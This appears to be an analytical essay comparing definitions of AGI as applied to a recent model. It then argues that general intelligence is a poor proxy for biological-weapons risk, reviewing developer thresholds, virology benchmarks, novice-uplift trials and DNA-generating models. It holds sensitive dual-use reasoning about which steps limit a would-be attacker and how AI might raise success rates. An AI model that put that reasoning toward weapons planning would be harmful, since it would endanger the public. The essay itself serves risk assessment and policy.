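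In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues presented a proof that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data. They showed that any method that could do this reliably in a reasonable time would also solve problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof lets the data follow any pattern, while human behaviour has a lot of structure. The same reply applies to the no-free-lunch theorems.

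In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the longest case that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence. They argue that a machine would need a mathematical model of the human mind, or of something equally capable, to do so. In their view, the mind is a complex system whose parts and relations keep changing as it interacts with its surroundings, so past data is never a fair sample of its future behavior and no set of equations can describe it well enough.

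Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weakest where it moves from "we can't model the mind" to "we can't match what it does". Aircraft designers didn't need a model of a bird to build something that flies. The book also has a chapter on why machines would not master human language, and ChatGPT came out a few months after the book. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that fluency isn't mastery, but then they need to name a task that would show the difference. Their point about changing conditions is still useful, because it predicts that models will be least reliable where the future differs most from the training data.

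### The ten tasks

In December 2024, the critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten such tasks. They wrote in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

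The judges may allow some tailoring, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task, but not ten entirely separate systems. The first four tasks are things an ordinary adult can do, the next two are expert work, and the rest are at the limits of what the most capable people can do.

| Task | Has AI done it? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything | Unclear |
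| Answer questions about new novels that go beyond the literal text | Unclear |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without unsupported claims | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve puzzles in it | Partly: Astra finished ARC's small grid games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unclear |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unclear: AI does long software tasks, but "bug-free" is strict |
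| Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost unaided | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Not shown |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | Arguable: AI has proved famous theorems, but none has clearly changed a field's paradigm |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form software can check | Probably |

On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. His statement now looks out of date for the last task, because in November AI systems produced machine-checked versions of new proofs. Passing the formal test would require 20 successes out of 20 on papers from different areas of mathematics, and the judges have not ruled on it.

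The list is an odd test of general intelligence, because almost no human would pass. A system that did all six easier tasks would still need to do two of the last four to pass. Chen and colleagues would put most of those four on their third level, which they don't think general intelligence requires. The first three tasks are more revealing, because people will reasonably hesitate to call a system general if it can prove a famous conjecture but can't reliably say why a scene in a film is funny. The abilities they test also get far less testing than mathematics does.

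### Marcus on Astra

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) conceded in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model was a genuine advance by several accounts. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that Astra wrote such models in its notes on ARC's games. Someone on the other side could feel just as vindicated, since a neural network produced those symbols without an engineer adding a separate symbolic program.

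He mainly questioned how robust the ability is. He expected the model to have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world and to perform best where software can check the answer. METR's November results fit that expectation. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had early access to the model. He called his assessment very tentative.

Another sceptic, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was blunter. He told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he was sure there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. He is very likely right, but this only refutes the claim that Astra matches all human abilities. It doesn't show that Astra lacks general intelligence, since people have general intelligence and can't do many things that are trivial for a computer.

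Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some independent researchers worry that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. Prompt optimisation can't explain all of Astra's performance, because the model still scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness.

### Whether a general system has to keep learning

Another objection, compatible with everything Astra can do today, is that language models don't improve with experience. A person in a new job is usually much better at it after a year, but a language model's weights stay fixed between releases. If general intelligence includes getting better with experience, the argument goes, no model with fixed weights has it.

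In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that whether memories sit in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that what matters is whether the whole system learns and adapts to its user. He added that plain written notes had turned out to go "unreasonably far", though two years earlier people thought models would need very long contexts instead.

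Brockman is right that where a memory is stored doesn't matter in itself, but it does matter whether notes can do the same job. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferences, and for procedures that someone can spell out, but less well for skills that are hard to describe. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by reading notes, and an editor's sense that a paragraph is dull may be hard to teach that way too.

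Astra's performance in games supports both sides of the argument. It invents a compact notation for a game and uses it very well. But Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese essay, points out that it then discards the notation instead of building on it in the next task. Brockman also said that some of the guidance OpenAI had carefully written for its models now makes Astra perform worse. Written lessons can evidently become outdated when the model changes, which isn't much of a problem for a person's own habits.

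Chen and colleagues reply to a related objection, that models need far more data than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. The two do play equally well, but on François Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, and how each would handle a new game matters more than how well they play chess.

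An experiment could settle much of the argument over whether notes can make up for fixed weights. Researchers could give a system a hundred related tasks over several weeks, let it keep notes without restriction, and compare its progress with that of people doing the same tasks. The fixed weights would hardly matter if the system improved as much as the people did, but the objection that notes are not enough would be right if it levelled off after a few tasks while they kept improving.

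### One system, several verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to GPT-6 Astra because that is the model Brockman and Huang had in mind. Its successors score somewhat higher on several tests, but probably not by enough to change which definitions they meet.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of an individual person (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Expert-level mathematics, science and code, and fluent conversation | Agreement that behaviour is enough |
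| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels | Skills beyond games with fixed rules |
| Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Levels of AGI) | Perhaps | Far above the median in mathematics, weaker at open-ended judgement | An agreed list of tasks |
| Full marks on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories | A score for Astra, and memory that lasts without outside notes |
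| Profile against a sample of adults (Google DeepMind) | No verdict | None yet | Data from people, and tests of several abilities |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | 41.4% on AutomationBench | Reliable, unsupervised work across most of the economy |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict | Nobody can compute the score | A threshold, and an agreed reference machine |
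| General factor or capability index | No verdict | 169 on Epoch's index | A threshold |

Chen and colleagues' definition, which has the least exact threshold, is the only one that Astra clearly meets. They accept that any precise line would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases, such as people, who are generally intelligent, and pocket calculators, which are not. Astra is obviously closer to the people. It has not been shown to meet most of the definitions with exact thresholds, often because nobody has run the test.

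Astra hasn't met OpenAI's own definition of AGI, among others. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", which is at least consistent with the company not applying its charter.

### Whether the dispute is only about words

Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, but those based on psychologists' lists of abilities, DeepMind's levels or learning efficiency didn't. Economic definitions couldn't settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

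Some of that evidence is already old, particularly the ARC scores, but the explanation for the conflicting verdicts still holds. The definitions measure different quantities, and each leaves something unstated, such as which people the machine has to beat, at which tasks and with what help. The answer depends largely on how those details are specified.

If people mean different things by "AGI", they could go on disagreeing about whether almost any machine has it. This undermines an argument in Huxiu, which says the disagreement shows that AGI hasn't arrived, since its arrival would end the debate.

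The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing what the two sides still disagree about. Without the word "intelligent", Chollet and the Nature group have nothing left to disagree about in the case of the two chess masters, because both accept that one master learned faster and that the two now play equally well. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the Nature piece, treats the whole question as verbal. It argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so current models have it in one sense and lack it in another.

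Brockman and Marcus would still disagree if neither used the term "AGI", because they make different predictions, either of which could be wrong. They accept the same scores for Astra, but Marcus expects its abilities to break down on messy, open-ended work, and Brockman is building a company on the expectation that they won't. Disagreements about whether notes can replace lasting learning, and whether success at mathematics carries over to work that no software can check, are also about what will happen and don't depend on the term.

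Part of the dispute is about the consequences of a definition, rather than words or facts. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition of AGI also determines when someone can announce that it has arrived, and that such an announcement can move share prices or trigger regulation. People may therefore defend a definition because of these effects. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote any definition that will have legal or financial force, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the definition later.

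## What these questions mean for judging biological risk

A model's general intelligence, however defined, is a poor guide to whether it could help someone start an epidemic. A model that knows a lot of biology might be able to do this, and it can also help researchers develop vaccines. Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI matters little for most purposes, but it could matter in biology because people may be tempted to use the answer as a safety test.

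We can't tell whether a model is dangerous just from how general its abilities are. Proving famous theorems doesn't show that a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, and a language model could do serious harm even if it only predicts the next token or isn't AGI.

A model's general ability is some evidence of biological risk. Scores on different benchmarks correlate, so a model that does well on other benchmarks is probably strong in biology too, which is a good reason to test it. But making a weapon depends on particular tasks, some of them physical, that no general benchmark includes. Restricting a model because of its general ability, without testing it, can also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% so that they would stop fewer legitimate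 requests. Anthropic still barred dual-use work, which could serve harmful as well as useful ends, in fields such as virology and toxicology.

A model that isn't AGI isn't necessarily safe, because people can still misuse it. Advice that fixes a failed experiment is just as useful if the model that gave it has no long-term memory and can't explain why a film is funny. "Only predicting" doesn't limit the harm either, because an accurate prediction of what an expert would write is expert advice.

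### Thresholds that don't mention AGI

The leading developers define danger in biology by what people could do with a model's help. They care about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they already have. The table summarises the biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). None of these thresholds mentions AGI. They also cover chemical weapons, and Google's covers radiological and nuclear weapons too.

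| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could do with it | Compared with | Latest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated | Met (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-funded team | Develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred top specialists | AI models of 2023 | Not met (Claude Mythos 5.2) |
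| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known threats | Tools of 2021 | Treated as met (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model itself with laboratory equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people | Not stated | Not met (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI | Not met (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |

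These verdicts are less definite than they look in a table. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced in July 2025 that, as a precaution, the company would treat that product as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. "High" can therefore mean that the company couldn't rule this ability out.

A model can also fall short of a threshold and still be dangerous. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic also revised the threshold's wording in May 2026, so "not CB-2" means something slightly different after that date.

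Google's assessment is a year old and predates Gemini 4, so it doesn't show how risky the company's current model is. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* warns that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain, because there is little historical or experimental data on attacks of this kind. Google has since added a lower level to its safety framework, covering help that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm.

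A single verdict on whether a model is AGI would leave out most of what the frameworks track. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and chemistry but Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and it also requires them during development if the model is rated Critical.

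The thresholds concern what a model could do for people if it had no safeguards, which differs from what the public can get from it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

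### From exam questions to expert opinion

Several kinds of evidence are relevant to these thresholds. Tests that more closely resemble real laboratory work generally cost more and have fewer participants.

Knowledge questions are the easiest to use, but they only show whether a model can supply facts. Those facts may be in any textbook, and knowing them is rarely the main obstacle. Troubleshooting questions are more informative because they test whether a model can work out what went wrong in an experiment and what to do next, a skill researchers often learn from colleagues rather than books.

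The best-known troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It has 322 questions, many with images. Each question lists several statements, and the solver gets credit only for picking every true one and no false ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the experts.

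Scores have risen since. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline that SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, now puts at 21.6%. The model did equally well on a revised version with fewer shortcuts to the right answer, so test-taking tricks probably don't explain the score. But SecureBio saw no sudden jump in biology ability. The model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

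Some less capable models also score far above the experts. On the questions without images, where experts scored 21.1%, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows its own model and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third among 13 models, at 52%.

All-or-nothing marking makes the gap between models and experts look larger. If a question has five statements and mistakes are independent, then:

chance of full credit = (chance of judging one statement correctly)^5

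Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly gets full credit on 22% of questions, and someone who judges 91% correctly gets full credit on 62%. So the model's score can be nearly three times the experts' even though it judges only about a quarter more statements correctly. The difference still matters, because in a long experiment one wrong judgement in ten is much better than one in four.

The virology test still leaves out much of what a beginner would have to do. Experts wrote the questions and had already noticed each problem and described it in technical language. A beginner may not realize that an experiment has failed, and even with a correct answer, they would have to put it into practice.

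Developers rely heavily on expert opinion for thresholds about new weapons. Anthropic had teams of specialists use Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios with a limit of 16 hours, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that producing the same work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without it. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

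With the model, experts therefore seem to produce plans much faster, but mostly ones that wouldn't work. The time savings are estimates, and measuring them would require comparable teams to do the same task without the model.

OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous new ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is striking because AI systems were so good at combining known tools in mathematics. The likely reason is again that software can quickly check a proof but not an idea about biology. The experts kept their requests simple to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so the result doesn't show what a specialist could have got from the model.

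Expert assessment is slow, and outsiders can't easily check it because publishing the details could be dangerous. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the verdict on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, which is a weakness when companies release new models every couple of months.

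### Trials on paper

Researchers measure uplift, or how much a model helps people, by giving one group the model and a comparison group only ordinary resources. An expert's opinion of the model's answers doesn't show whether they help anyone. Anthropic reported two of these controlled trials for Claude Mythos Preview, separately from its expert testing and automated tests.

In an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those with ordinary internet access averaged 25% of the marks, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times as much. The groups were small, and each average had a margin of 13 points either way. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards that month because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold.

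*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covered a wider range of tasks. Its participants were 57 biology novices, and its eight sets of computer-based tasks included the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long coding task each.

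Novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all they could from the models.

Some of this uplift largely restates the benchmark scores. If a model can answer most of an exam, a beginner who copies its answers will score higher whether or not they have learned anything, and only a laboratory test can show whether they have learned something they could use at a bench.

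### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Over eight weeks, everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions and try five tasks that together model a virology workflow, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Staff taught them safety but gave no technical help, and the people who marked the results didn't know who had used AI.

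The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

People with AI did better on other measures. In the most basic core task, keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without AI, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

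After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. I think the trial is evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, and weak evidence for a modest one.

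### Why high scores and a small effect can both be true

The same models that beat virologists on an exam barely helped beginners finish the lab work, partly because the work takes physical skill. A person can read a correct description of how to handle cells and still contaminate them. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos show how to do the steps by hand.

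People also didn't use the models as effectively as they could have. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to describe a problem. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Beginners often can't spot a bad suggestion and ask a better question, as an expert can. In the task that required the most exact technical details, the models often got those details wrong, and the AI group ordered the right materials no more often than the other group.

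The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were around 6%. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

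The trial is weaker evidence about the present because models have improved since it ran. Participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The best score on the virology test has since risen from about 44% to 61%. Better models should make fewer mistakes in technical details, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Neither change helps as much with poor manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

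Automated laboratories could matter more, because they might remove the need for people with practical laboratory skills. Sequitur Research tested how much of a multi-week project with harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra could run in a simulated, well-equipped laboratory. According to the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI has no threshold yet for a concerning result. A simulation also leaves out many of the ways real equipment fails.

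The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately rather than as one project. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. A real attempt could therefore fail at stages the trial didn't include.

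### Models that predict DNA

Some models trained to predict never learn from human language. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter of DNA. It has 40 billion weights, was trained on about 9 trillion letters from every major kind of organism, and can process a million letters at once.

A model learns something about biology by predicting DNA for much the same reason that it learns about the world by predicting text. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a change that makes a sequence much less probable is more likely to be harmful. On this basis, Evo 2 could separate harmful from harmless variants of a gene linked to breast cancer with about 90% accuracy, without being trained for that task.

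In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported that Evo models had generated complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The researchers trained the models further on one well-studied family of these viruses, filtered the output with software, and made and tested about 300 of the designs, of which 16 worked. The designs could be useful because phages that kill bacteria are a possible treatment for antibiotic-resistant infections.

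A system can evidently be creative in one field without being generally intelligent. New designs that work meet the usual definition of creativity, at least the kind that explores within existing rules, but Evo 2 is narrow under every definition of general intelligence. It can't hold a conversation, learn a game or do anyone's job.

How hazardous a model is also differs from how general it is. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, so the model predicted those sequences poorly. The phage designs were low-risk because of the viruses the researchers chose and the precautions they took, not because the model lacked generality. People also did much of the work, including choosing the starting point, building the filters and running the experiments. An assessor who looked only for AGI would ignore biological models, although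 some future ones could be more hazardous than a chatbot that can do almost everything else.

The US National Academies assessed such tools in a March 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. Its committee concluded that AI could design relatively simple biological structures, such as individual molecules, but couldn't design a new self-replicating virus, partly because suitable training data didn't exist. The committee noted that someone would still have to turn any design into a physical product. It recommended watching for new data sets and abilities that would change these conclusions.

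The phage result came six months later and means the conclusion about viruses needs qualifying, but it doesn't overturn the committee's reasoning. The models worked from a known virus in one of the simplest families and had thousands of related genomes to learn from, so the result fits the view that data is a main constraint. It is little evidence that anyone could do the same for more complex viruses with less data.

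The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and many governments support, is a later official assessment of general-purpose models. It notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Like OpenAI's High rating, this is a weaker finding than a demonstration that the models can give such help.

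### One weak step

A simple calculation with invented figures shows why an overall score is a poor guide to a specific hazard. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and a test reports the average success rate across them as 90%. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, the project succeeds 35% of the time, as in the earlier example of compounding errors. But the average is also 90% if nine steps succeed 99.4% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time:

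0.994^9 × 0.05 = 4.7%

The score is the same, but the risk is more than seven times lower. Even if the nine easy steps never failed, the project would still succeed only 5% of the time.

An average score can also understate an increase in risk. If a new model raises the weak step from 5% to 50%, the average rises only from 90% to 94.5%, which looks like routine progress on a benchmark. But the project's chance of success rises tenfold, from 4.7% to 47%. So a small gain in a general score isn't reassuring until we know which step it came from.

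The number of attempts also matters. A step that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 20 independent attempts 64% of the time. That helps only people who can make 20 attempts and tell which one worked. The phage researchers could do both, so a success rate of about 5% was enough for them. A beginner with few materials and no way to check the result might make no progress with the same success rate.

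### What to ask instead

"Is it AGI?" has no useful answer for someone deciding whether to release a model or restrict it. These questions are harder to answer but much closer to the decision:

1. Who would use the model, and what can they already do? A beginner may need help with basic technique, while a funded team may lack only one rare specialist. The same model can be nearly useless to one and valuable to the other.
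2. Which step holds those people back, and does the model help with that step? Evidence that it helps with the other nine is mostly beside the point.
3. What would they use otherwise? OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic, for new weapons, with the AI models of 2023. Against a comparison group that already has today's freely downloadable models, the uplift from any one new model would probably be smaller, though the total risk would not be.
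4. Which system did the testers examine? Tools, memory and the software around a model can change its results greatly, and a test with safeguards on measures something different from a test with them off.
5. How large an effect could the study have missed? A trial that would overlook a doubling of the odds two times in three can't establish that a model is safe.
6. What result would have changed the verdict? Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2, but complained that the company hadn't made clear how high the numbers would have to go. Unless a developer says so before the test, each modest improvement can pass as more of the same.
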